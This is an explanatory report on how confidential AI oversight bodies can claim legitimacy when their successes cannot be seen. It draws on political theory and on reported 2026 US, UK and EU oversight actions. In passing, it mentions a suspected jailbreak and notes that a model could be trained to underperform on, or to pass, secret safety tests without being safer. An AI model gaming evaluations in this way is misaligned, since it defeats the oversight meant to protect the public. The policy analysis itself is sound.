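# How a Confidential AI Overseer Can Earn Legitimacy When the Public Cannot See Its Successes

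## What output legitimacy is, and why unseen success is a problem for it

A confidential AI overseer is a body that checks frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the companies that develop them, and keeps most of its criteria, findings or decisions from the public. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The overseer's main concern is that such a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one, so the chief result of doing its work well is that no catastrophe happens. This makes it an awkward case for political theory, where a common defence of an unelected body's power is that it gets good results.

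Four kinds of body fit the description. A government testing body measures what new models can do, and it becomes confidential when it stops publishing its findings. The Trump administration reportedly told a body attached to the US Commerce Department to stop publishing (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). An intelligence agency can set the threshold at which a model needs special handling. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) does this with a classified benchmark under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). An outside auditor inspects a developer's models or safeguards under a duty of secrecy. A company's internal safety board reviews the company's own models and advises or decides on their release.

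### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Arguments about legitimacy often confuse the two, so this report uses "legitimacy" for the right and "perceived legitimacy" for the belief, which surveys can measure.

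The sociological sense of legitimacy comes from Max Weber, who is usually read as leaving out normative standards altogether. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes his view that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in the law. This faith can differ from whether the regime has a right to rule. A public might trust an overseer that approves dangerous models, or distrust one that is careful and effective.

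An institution with the right to rule gives people a reason to obey even when they disagree with it. Buchanan and Keohane call such reasons "content-independent", because they hold whatever one thinks of the particular ruling. A developer ordered by such an institution to hold back a model would have a reason to obey even if its own staff thought the model harmless. The philosopher Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis" is one account of where these reasons come from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, one party normally has authority over another when the second would act better, by the reasons that already apply to it, by following the first party's directives than by relying on its own judgement. A developer already has good reason not to cause a catastrophe. On this account, an overseer's authority over the developer would therefore depend on results, because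 the overseer would have authority if obeying it made catastrophe less likely than relying on the developer's own judgement would.

### By, for and with the people

Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that belief in a government's legitimacy leads people to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without that belief, a government would be ineffective or would have to run a police state. The more a policy interferes with life, liberty or property, the stronger its justification must be. AI oversight needs a strong justification because a delay can cost a developer a great deal of money and a wrong clearance can kill bystanders.

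Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, divides arguments for legitimacy into two families, a distinction he drew in 1970 and developed in a 1999 book. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from the say that the governed have in what is decided and by whom, through elections, participation and public debate. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from policies that solve their common problems. Both assume that government must serve the common good, but they differ over the main threat to it. Thinkers in the output tradition, which Scharpf traces from Aristotle and Montesquieu to the *Federalist Papers*, fear the tyranny of a majority as much as the self-interest of rulers, so they see a role for courts, central banks and regulatory agencies that majorities do not control. An expert body that checks AI models is an institution of this kind.

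Output legitimacy requires more than effectiveness, however. Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, rejects the common use of the two terms as synonyms and asks whether the results serve the public interest. An overseer could be very effective at stopping models and still fail this test, for example if it mainly stopped those of a favoured company's rivals. Steffek also warns of paternalism, where experts act on the interests they assume citizens have and never confront the interests citizens express.

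Scharpf also did not think that good results alone could make an institution legitimate. He allows for trade-offs between input and output legitimacy but denies that strength in one can fully make up for weakness in the other. On his account, independent agencies are still under indirect electoral control. Legislation sets their purposes and means, and ordinary legislation can reverse their choices or end their independence if they stay in conflict with what political majorities strongly want. This control is weak for a confidential overseer, because a legislature can hardly correct a failure it does not know about.

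Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process between input and output. The term is borrowed from systems theory, and several scholars, mainly in Germany and neighbouring countries, had already used it for the quality of decision-making when the political scientist Vivien Schmidt set out to build a more general theory around it. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) traced the terms input and output to the systems theory of David Easton, who had left what happens inside the political system largely blank, and she sought to fill in that "black box". She added consultation with the people to government by and for the people. The standards for judging the process are accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to interested groups. Some versions of the list also include efficacy, but Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing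 throughput legitimacy*, set it aside as mainly technical.

Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good results may make up for little participation, and strong participation for poor results, but even the best process cannot make up for bad results or missing participation. A corrupt, biased or incompetent process, however, casts doubt on both the results and the participation. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the European Union, and gave the Union's opponents an argument about its lack of democracy.

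One scandal illustrates the claim but doesn't establish it, and the example concerns how people came to see the Commission, which is perceived legitimacy. The normative version is still plausible, because a flawless procedure that fails to prevent a catastrophe has not served its purpose. Schmidt and Wood add that process matters most where voters are far from the decision and results are uncertain, at least in the short term. A confidential AI overseer is in that position, but secrecy removes most of the transparency and openness that a good process depends on.

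### What the public sees

Scharpf argues that the most voters can reasonably ask of an international treaty is a better outcome than they would have had without it. An overseer's results are likewise judged against what would have happened if it had not existed or had not acted.

For any one model, the overseer either intervenes, by delaying, restricting or blocking it, or lets it go ahead. If the developer had released the model as planned, it either would or would not have caused a catastrophe.

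| | The model would have caused a catastrophe | The model would not have caused a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer intervenes** | Correct intervention. The public sees a delay and no disaster. | Needless intervention. The public sees a delay and no disaster. |
| **The overseer does not intervene** | Wrong clearance. The public sees a release and then a disaster. | Correct clearance. The public sees a release and no disaster. |

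The upper two cells look the same from outside, but they are the two an overseer most needs people to tell apart. The overseer has saved a great many lives in one and delayed a useful product for no benefit in the other. Suppose one overseer reviews a hundred models, five of which would have caused a catastrophe, and stops exactly those five. Another reviews a hundred harmless models and stops five by mistake. Both leave the same public record of five delays, ninety-five releases and no disasters.

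Correct clearances are hard for the public to judge for a different reason. When a cleared model comes out and does no great harm, the overseer may have examined it closely and understood it, or may have barely looked. It may even have cleared a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and nine times out of ten the public would still see a release and no disaster. Until a wrong clearance causes harm, outsiders cannot tell skill from luck. Statistics can show how far a long run of years without a disaster reduces that doubt.

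The table overstates what the public can observe because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that people can see a delay. If the overseer keeps its interventions secret, or the developer attributes a late release to ordinary business reasons, then three of the four cells look the same to the public, which sees only that no disaster has occurred. The second assumption is that harm comes quickly and that people can trace it to a model. If harm is slow or has many causes, people might be unsure whether even a wrong clearance was wrong.

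The public can more easily judge other independent bodies by their results. The European Central Bank, one of Scharpf's examples, has a mandate to maintain price stability and is more insulated from politicians than any national central bank was. But a citizen who knows nothing of its deliberations can still look up the inflation rate and ask whether the bank has kept it down. Economists may disagree about how much credit the bank deserves, but they can base their arguments on a published figure.

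Intelligence services are closer to the AI case. Seven months after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, John F. Kennedy told the staff of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted," and consoled them that history would judge their efforts significant (Kennedy, 1961, *Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*). A president can at least read the agency's files. An AI overseer's files could settle less, because two separate things hide its successes. The first is secrecy, which hides the test results, the reasoning and perhaps the decision itself, and which disclosure would remove. The second is that nobody, including the overseer's own staff, can observe what would have happened without the intervention, since a model they stopped never ran in the world as its developer intended. Full access to the records would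 therefore show whether an intervention had good grounds, but not which of the upper two cells it belonged in.

### The damage to right and to belief

The harm secrecy does to output legitimacy in the normative sense is easy to overstate. Buchanan and Keohane's "comparative benefit" test, one of their tests of a right to rule, requires an institution to provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and the institution's claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. An overseer that prevents catastrophes provides such a benefit whether or not anyone knows it. On a strict reading of the test, secrecy leaves the overseer's right to rule intact and only makes it hard to confirm.

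Buchanan and Keohane also ask how outsiders could apply the test, which they call the problem of factual knowledge. Judging an institution takes a lot of information about its workings, its effects and the likely effects of the alternatives, and insiders hold most of it. They suggest that outsiders look instead at whether the institution gives out the information needed to assess it. Persistent refusal creates a presumption that the institution is illegitimate. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who may infer that the car is bad if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. The American arrangement starts under suspicion by that standard, since the administration has declined to produce key documents on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

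The comparison with the car is weaker for an AI overseer than for the bodies Buchanan and Keohane had in mind, such as the World Trade Organization. The seller of a sound car loses nothing by an inspection, so a refusal suggests that something is wrong. An excellent AI overseer may have a strong reason to refuse, because a detailed account of how a model could help to build a weapon could also help someone build one. If good and bad overseers both refuse, the refusal is little evidence of which kind an overseer is. Buchanan and Keohane leave room for this, since they treat the presumption in favour of transparency as very strong but open to rebuttal. Citizens still have no evidence of either success or failure, and an authority that justifies itself by its results owes them some evidence of success. The buyer in the example does not need to understand engines, since a trusted mechanic could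 inspect the car instead.

Unseen success also harms the results themselves. Of the four cells, only a wrong clearance is certain to bring the overseer public blame. A needless intervention looks like a prudent one, so an overseer that cares about its reputation has reason to intervene too often. Developers push the other way, because they bear the cost of delay and can complain about it in private. The public cannot see which pressure is stronger and cannot correct for either.

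Perceived legitimacy suffers differently. Because a needless intervention looks exactly like a correct one, an overseer can claim successes it did not have, and no outsider can disprove the claim. This can happen without anyone lying. Staff who believe in their own danger threshold will tend to count every model they stopped as a catastrophe they prevented, and nothing will ever contradict them because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The risk is greatest where one body both writes the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this objection to the NSA's role, pointing out that no outside party with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors, and it contrasts "institutional faith" with verifiable evidence.

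This harms honest overseers too. Buchanan and Keohane expect outsiders who lack information to discount what insiders tell them, and they will discount true claims as much as false ones. The public's opinion of an overseer then no longer depends on how well it performs. That opinion may be too high in quiet years, when a negligent overseer and an excellent one look alike, and too low after the first disaster, when the only result anyone can verify is a failure.

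### Four views and three questions

There are four main views of how such a body could still earn legitimacy. The simplest is that good results are enough, whether or not outsiders can see them. A more democratic view is that it needs second-order publicity, in which the public debates and approves the rules about what may stay secret while the secrets themselves remain hidden. A third is that it needs cleared reviewers, outsiders who may see the secret records and report publicly on what they find. The last is that an overseer earns legitimacy by answering for its failures, which do become public.

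These views differ on what a period without catastrophe proves about the overseer, whether tests and near misses can stand in for results that nobody can observe, and whether people give credit for prevention they cannot see. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, either because it was stopped or by chance.

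## What today's confidential AI overseers tell the public

Most of the confidential oversight of AI in the United States began in June 2026. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. By the end of October, his administration had forced one developer to withdraw two models, asked another to limit a release, and finished a model-review framework that it refused to publish. Britain and the European Union (EU) also examine frontier models but disclose more about how they do it.

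### What the executive order set up

In section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they also had to create a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to covered models. The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, such as the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House.

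Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Many accounts instead describe the period as 30 days before public release.

Only skill at hacking and cyber defence counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not meet it. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet and gives no official the power to stop a release.

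Trump disclaimed any power under section 3 to impose a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

In a social media post quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," arguing that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. The order doesn't cover all new models, but for those it does cover, an official applies a secret test and the government then looks at them before anyone else outside the company, which is oversight in the ordinary sense. In the same article, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary process but worried that the order is vague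 about how the NSA director chooses models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Outsiders cannot check for any of these while the participants, the criteria and the length of each review are secret.

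### The halt to public test reports

According to Hsiao's account of 10 June, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created, and it tests models for cyber and biological risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The report of the halt relies on unnamed sources, and the attribution to Cairncross deserves less confidence because it comes from a minor investment site.

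CAISI had published some of its evaluations. Under its earlier name, it released joint reports with its British counterpart in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it had no duty to publish, so the government could end publication with a single instruction, without changing the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements, which gave the government access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before and after release, did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

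The halt also deprived the public of government findings on biological risks. CAISI's work includes these risks, but the NSA's benchmark does not measure them and the executive order does not cover them.

### The June suspension

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company cut off every customer to avoid compliance problems, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

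Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed later in the nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework. The government used an export-control power it had never before applied to AI model access. It first let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but it has not published their names or the criteria for selecting them. The Commerce Department lifted all controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

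The harm from this intervention was visible to anyone. Customers around the world lost access to a newly launched model for nearly three weeks, with almost no warning. RUSI says the intervention also did diplomatic harm, because allied countries learned that the United States could cut off their access overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen the case for those countries to build their own models.

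The benefit is much harder to see. Lutnick invoked national security, and according to RUSI there was also a disagreement about a suspected jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. Whether the suspension was worth it depends on how reliably the jailbreak worked, what an attacker could have done with it, and whether anyone would have used it to cause serious harm between 12 June and 1 July. Testers can measure how well a jailbreak works and what it makes possible, and they can publish at least a summary. But no record at the Commerce Department or Anthropic can show what attackers would have done in those nineteen days without the suspension.

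People with access to the evidence also disagreed about the flaw. After a meeting at the G7 summit, the White House and Anthropic began working on a framework for judging how severe such flaws are, which suggests they had no shared scale when Lutnick acted.

The suspension may have been necessary even if no catastrophe follows the models' return. The developer might have fixed the flaw in the meantime, or the trusted partners might have used their early access to repair their own systems.

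The public knew about the June suspension because Fable 5 was already on sale. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to distribute its newest models only to partners the government had vetted. Customers saw a narrow launch, but nobody lost a service they were already using. Under the framework, a delay could be even less visible, because the government can examine a model before the developer has announced it or set a release date.

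These events also affect how voluntary the framework is. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The order's text goes against that reading, and a developer may legally decline to take part. But every developer now knows that the Commerce Department can withdraw a model within hours by other means, and RUSI points out that good relations with the US security establishment are also very valuable commercially. A developer's consent under those conditions does little to justify the government's authority over it, and nobody has asked the people a dangerous model might harm for their consent.

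### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its AI framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials met a few companies and told them the government would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

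The secrecy could reduce the number of models the government sees. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. At the briefing, officials told the companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry could not tell which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access.

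Early access to a powerful model gives those partners an advantage over their competitors. If officials chose companies they favoured, the framework would fail Steffek's public-interest test. Outsiders cannot check for favouritism without knowing the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right, including Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, called for the framework's release in a letter that Semafor reported on (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner was still asking whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

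### The lawsuit and the refusal

Protect Democracy had asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July with little more than a press release.

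Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, the legal authority, and the criteria for granting or withholding access. It did not request the classified benchmark or thresholds. It argued that new models appear every few weeks, so information released on an ordinary schedule would come too late to influence how the government reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

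*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the first records as 132 pages that the government had redacted nearly in full. They revealed little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had joined the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and The Information reported that the government's later refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

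That refusal is dated 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. It supplied a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. Protect Democracy had asked for such a list in advance in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

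The index is still one of the more informative public documents about the arrangement. It lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message was sent before the framework was finished, around the time selected partners were getting Mythos 5 back and OpenAI was limiting its release. The messages show that officials were deciding who could use particular models. The number of models the government reviewed is unclear, because several messages may concern the same one.

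The government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, but it withheld that draft too. The draft reportedly includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. Governments often withhold legal advice, but doing so here leaves citizens without an official account of which law authorizes these arrangements. Scharpf expected legislation to set an independent agency's purposes and means, and Congress has passed no such law here.

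### Whether the framework is classified

Reports differ on whether the framework is classified. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Constantin (2026) also pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In August, a White House official seemed to confirm that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that the government would not "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy relied on that remark in its complaint.

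In October, however, the government withheld the framework under Exemption 1 and other exemptions of the Act. According to the Department of Justice's guide, Exemption 1 covers only information that is "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. The government is therefore now claiming that the framework, or something in it, is classified.

The October position carries more weight than an unnamed official's comment to a reporter, because the government has to defend it in court. But it does not show that the framework was classified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the unnamed official may have been speaking loosely. The claim is harder to assess because three companies had commented on a draft, and the government can normally share classified material only with people who hold a security clearance.

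A ruling against the classification might not release the document, because the government also cited a cybersecurity law and Exemption 5, which protects presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. The protection for deliberation normally covers advice given before a decision, so it would be an unusual basis for withholding a framework that the White House had called complete. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November, and none had been reported by early December.

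The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer who knew the NSA's test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, and attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test. Neither reason obviously applies to the number of models reviewed, the legal authority for the reviews, or the steps a developer must follow. A seven-page procedure might contain sensitive passages, but the government claims it cannot release any part of it.

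### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI. The British government created it in 2023 as part of its technology ministry, without a dedicated law, and it depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. It can publish findings about a model, but it does not license models or certify them as safe, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

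The institute publishes a good deal of research and some of its test results. Its 2024 joint reports with the Americans named the models tested and described their performance, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. It withholds anything too sensitive for commercial or security reasons, as well as the details of many of its methods, which it says developers could use to manipulate the results.

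This gives the British public much more information than Americans have had since June, but the institute chooses what to publish. A reader of a favourable report cannot tell whether a worse one about another model went unpublished. Readers also cannot easily tell what the testing changed, since a developer may quietly fix a problem before releasing the model.

The EU's overseer, the AI Office, has the firmest legal basis. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed in 2024. Under Article 91 the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating a serious risk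 across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A request for access must state its legal basis and reasons in writing, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

The Act also sets a public threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in that category. The comparison with the NSA's threshold is imperfect, because publishing an amount of computing doesn't help attackers, whereas publishing a threshold for hacking skill might. But the EU's example shows that a government can name the models it watches most closely without revealing how to misuse them.

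RUSI sees the EU's published legal basis as the central difference from the American order. It says government access to models is not new or necessarily illegitimate, but American officials get it under criteria that nobody outside can see. However, RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They may show more to a body that cannot punish them.

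The public can read in the EU AI Act what the AI Office may do and on what grounds. But Articles 91 and 92 do not require the Office to announce an evaluation or publish the findings, and the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began only in August 2026, so there is little record yet of how much it will disclose voluntarily.

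The table compares these bodies, with a separate row for the Commerce Department because its export controls, unlike the framework, can compel a developer.

| Body | Who authorised it | Criteria public? | Number of reviews public? | Outcomes public? | Reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA director and the review framework (US)** | The president, by executive order | No. The benchmark is classified and the framework withheld. | No | No routine publication | No |
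| **CAISI (US)** | The executive branch, with access by agreement with developers | Partly, in reports from before the halt | No full count | Some before June 2026, reportedly none since | Partly, in the same reports |
| **Commerce Department export controls (US)** | Congress, through general export-control law | The general rules are public, but not how officials applied them to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Yes for the June suspension | Only in broad terms |
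| **AI Security Institute (UK)** | Ministers, without a dedicated law | Partly. It withholds details of its methods. | Occasional totals | Selected findings | Partly, in published reports |
| **AI Office (EU)** | The European Parliament and Council, through the AI Act | Yes, the legal grounds and the computing threshold | No duty to publish under Articles 91 and 92 | No duty to publish under Articles 91 and 92 | The developer must get reasons for a request, but the public need not |

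## The view that good results are enough

A defender of the American arrangement could accept that it discloses little and still think it legitimate. On this view, people need protection from dangerous models far more than they need an account of how officials provide it, and a body that protects them has earned its authority. Few political theorists hold this view without conditions. The scholars who come closest wrote about regulators, central banks and international organizations, and their conditions are hard for a secret body to meet.

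### Why give power to people nobody elected

Majone (1998) argues in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that politicians who may soon lose office have little reason to pursue policies that will pay off only after the next election, and that a majority cannot stop a later one from undoing its work. His main example is the privatized utility. Once a company has laid its pipes it cannot move them, so politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below cost. Companies foresee this and invest too little. Some economic historians think this is why nearly thirty American states created commissions between 1907 and 1922 to take over utility regulation from the cities. A government makes its promises believable by handing such decisions to a regulator who does not face the voters.

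Preventing an AI catastrophe has the same timing problem. The drawbacks of delaying a model are immediate, while the benefits come later, if at all. A politician close to an election therefore has a strong incentive to approve a popular model, while an official with a fixed task and a secure job has less. Developers could also benefit, because they could plan around stable rules instead of getting ninety minutes' notice, as Anthropic did in June.

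*In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) gives three justifications for keeping some decisions away from elections. First, most citizens have neither the time nor the expertise for technical questions. Second, courts and similar bodies protect individuals and minorities from the majority. Third, open politics often favours small, well-organized groups over a majority whose interests are spread thinly or lie far in the future. In trade policy, a protected industry lobbies hard for its tariff while millions of consumers barely notice the higher price. An insulated body can correct for this, so Moravcsik thinks the EU may represent people better because it is, in a narrow sense, less democratic.

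The argument about organized groups suits AI particularly well because a handful of developers gain a great deal from a quick release, while the risk of a catastrophe is spread over everyone, including people too young to vote. Steffek (2014), in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*, warns that some ways of giving people more say can strengthen powerful states and industry lobbies. In the 2015 version, he argues that an organization's ability to serve the public interest depends on keeping powerful factions in check, protecting human rights and making well-informed decisions, and that this may require shielding it from some political pressure. Steffek was writing about international organizations, but a national AI overseer's decisions also affect people abroad. A model cleared in Washington could harm people in Lagos or Jakarta, who have no vote there but would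 still be protected by good results.

Neither Majone's argument nor Moravcsik's justifies secrecy. Majone wanted regulators to be independent of politicians, but he criticized British utility regulators for keeping crucial facts from the public. Moravcsik's EU officials work under "intense public scrutiny", with so many governments and parliamentarians involved that "there can be no such thing as a monopoly of information". The NSA director is in nearly the opposite position, working for the president and using criteria the public cannot see. The American arrangement therefore hides decisions from voters without making those decisions independent of politicians, and it loses much of the credibility that was Majone's reason for delegating.

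### What secrecy protects

Secrecy has to be justified separately, and there are some good reasons for it. Published tests are easy to game. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. An AI developer that knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass a safety test without making the model any safer. The UK AI Security Institute withholds details of its methods partly for this reason.

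Publishing the threshold could also help attackers. If they knew exactly how much hacking skill made a model "covered", they could look for the strongest model just below the threshold, which would have been released without a review. Thieves could use a list of unreleased models above the threshold to choose which ones to steal. These dangers shrink after release, when attackers can test a model themselves and its developer advertises what it can do.

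Confidentiality may also get the overseer more information. A developer that shows officials an unreleased model and its weak points risks a leak that could help competitors, thieves and future litigants, and under a voluntary scheme it can decline. But the evidence that confidentiality makes developers more open is thin. Developers are reportedly reluctant to open up to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, which is a different concern from publicity. In the United States, the secrecy of the framework itself threatened to put companies off, because they want to know the rules before handing over their secrets.

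An AI overseer has good reason to hide test questions, the details of dangerous capabilities and what a developer reveals about an unreleased product. Whether it can still base its authority on results depends on four conditions that the arguments for insulated experts rely on: nearly everyone shares its goal, someone else can measure its results, its work has limited effects on who gains and who loses, and its mandate can be withdrawn.

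### A goal that nearly everyone shares

In a later article, Majone says that unelected bodies raise relatively minor problems of legitimacy because their tasks are narrow and their independence is usually limited. His argument works best for policies that make some people better off and nobody worse off, because experts can choose the means when everyone agrees on the goal.

Almost everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people can disagree about how much risk an overseer should accept and how much delay it should impose. Suppose that delaying a model's release by a month would let its developer remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. On average, the delay would save ten lives. Suppose also that releasing the model now would help doctors save twenty lives during that month. Someone who wants to minimize expected deaths would release it, while someone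 who thinks a society should accept some extra expected deaths to avoid a mass disaster would wait. Expertise in testing would not settle their disagreement, because they could already agree on every fact about the model.

A defender can reply that elected politicians should set the acceptable risk and leave the measuring to experts. Majone would agree, since he thinks only politicians who answer to voters should resolve the conflict when a regulator's decisions affect other important values. A legislature could, for example, tell the overseer to block any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people. This is a good reply to the disagreement over values, but Trump's order sets no such limit. Nobody yet knows how to measure a risk that small for an AI model, so an overseer given that limit would still have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model met it.

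Steffek's warning about technocratic paternalism applies to this discretion. Officials might assume that citizens want the least possible risk, or that they want above all to stay ahead of China, and never find out whether they were right. Even careful polling may not solve this problem. In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, their 2006 reply to the defenders of insulated bodies, Follesdal and Hix argue that people work out what they want partly by hearing rival parties debate it. On a question as new as acceptable AI risk, many people may have no settled preference for an expert to discover.

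Moravcsik observes that the EU mostly handles matters voters care little about, so giving them more chances to take part would change little. Follesdal and Hix answer that voters may not care because nobody has offered them a debate. A confidential overseer could likewise create the indifference that seems to justify leaving the public out. Scharpf (2013) points out in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse* that an authority needs more justification as an issue becomes more prominent, so this excuse would also fail once people started to care.

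Steffek's own remedy is a broad debate about what the public interest is, held when needed, in a setting that keeps powerful factions from dominating it. A government could debate acceptable risk in this way without publishing a single test question. Majone is sceptical about such debates, at least where some people will gain at others' expense. In a response to Moravcsik, he says that participation can produce more dissension, as the endless arguments over European farm subsidies show. He may well be right that people would not agree about AI either. But officials will settle on some level of risk whether or not there is a debate, and the prospect of disagreement is a poor reason for them to do so in private.

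### A result that someone else can measure

The European Central Bank (ECB) keeps a good deal confidential, including how individual members of its governing council vote. But Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the euro area's inflation rate every month, and the ECB cannot withhold it. When inflation passed 10 per cent in the autumn of 2022, against a target of 2 per cent, the public did not have to rely on the ECB for the figure.

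Inflation figures also show the public when a central bank errs in either direction. A bank that is too lax will tend to overshoot its target, and one that is too strict will tend to undershoot it, as the ECB did for much of the 2010s. No published figure shows whether an AI overseer is too lax or too strict. Inflation figures come out twelve times a year, whereas an overseer might go a decade without a single event from which the public could learn anything.

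A central bank's successes are also hard to verify, because nobody can observe what inflation would have been under a different policy. Economists can at least compare many countries over many decades, with different banks and policies, but there are only a few AI overseers and none has a long record.

Independent researchers helped expose Volkswagen's emissions fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without seeing the company's software. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once it is on sale, and may find that an overseer should not have cleared it. But they cannot measure the catastrophe a model would have caused if the overseer had not stopped it.

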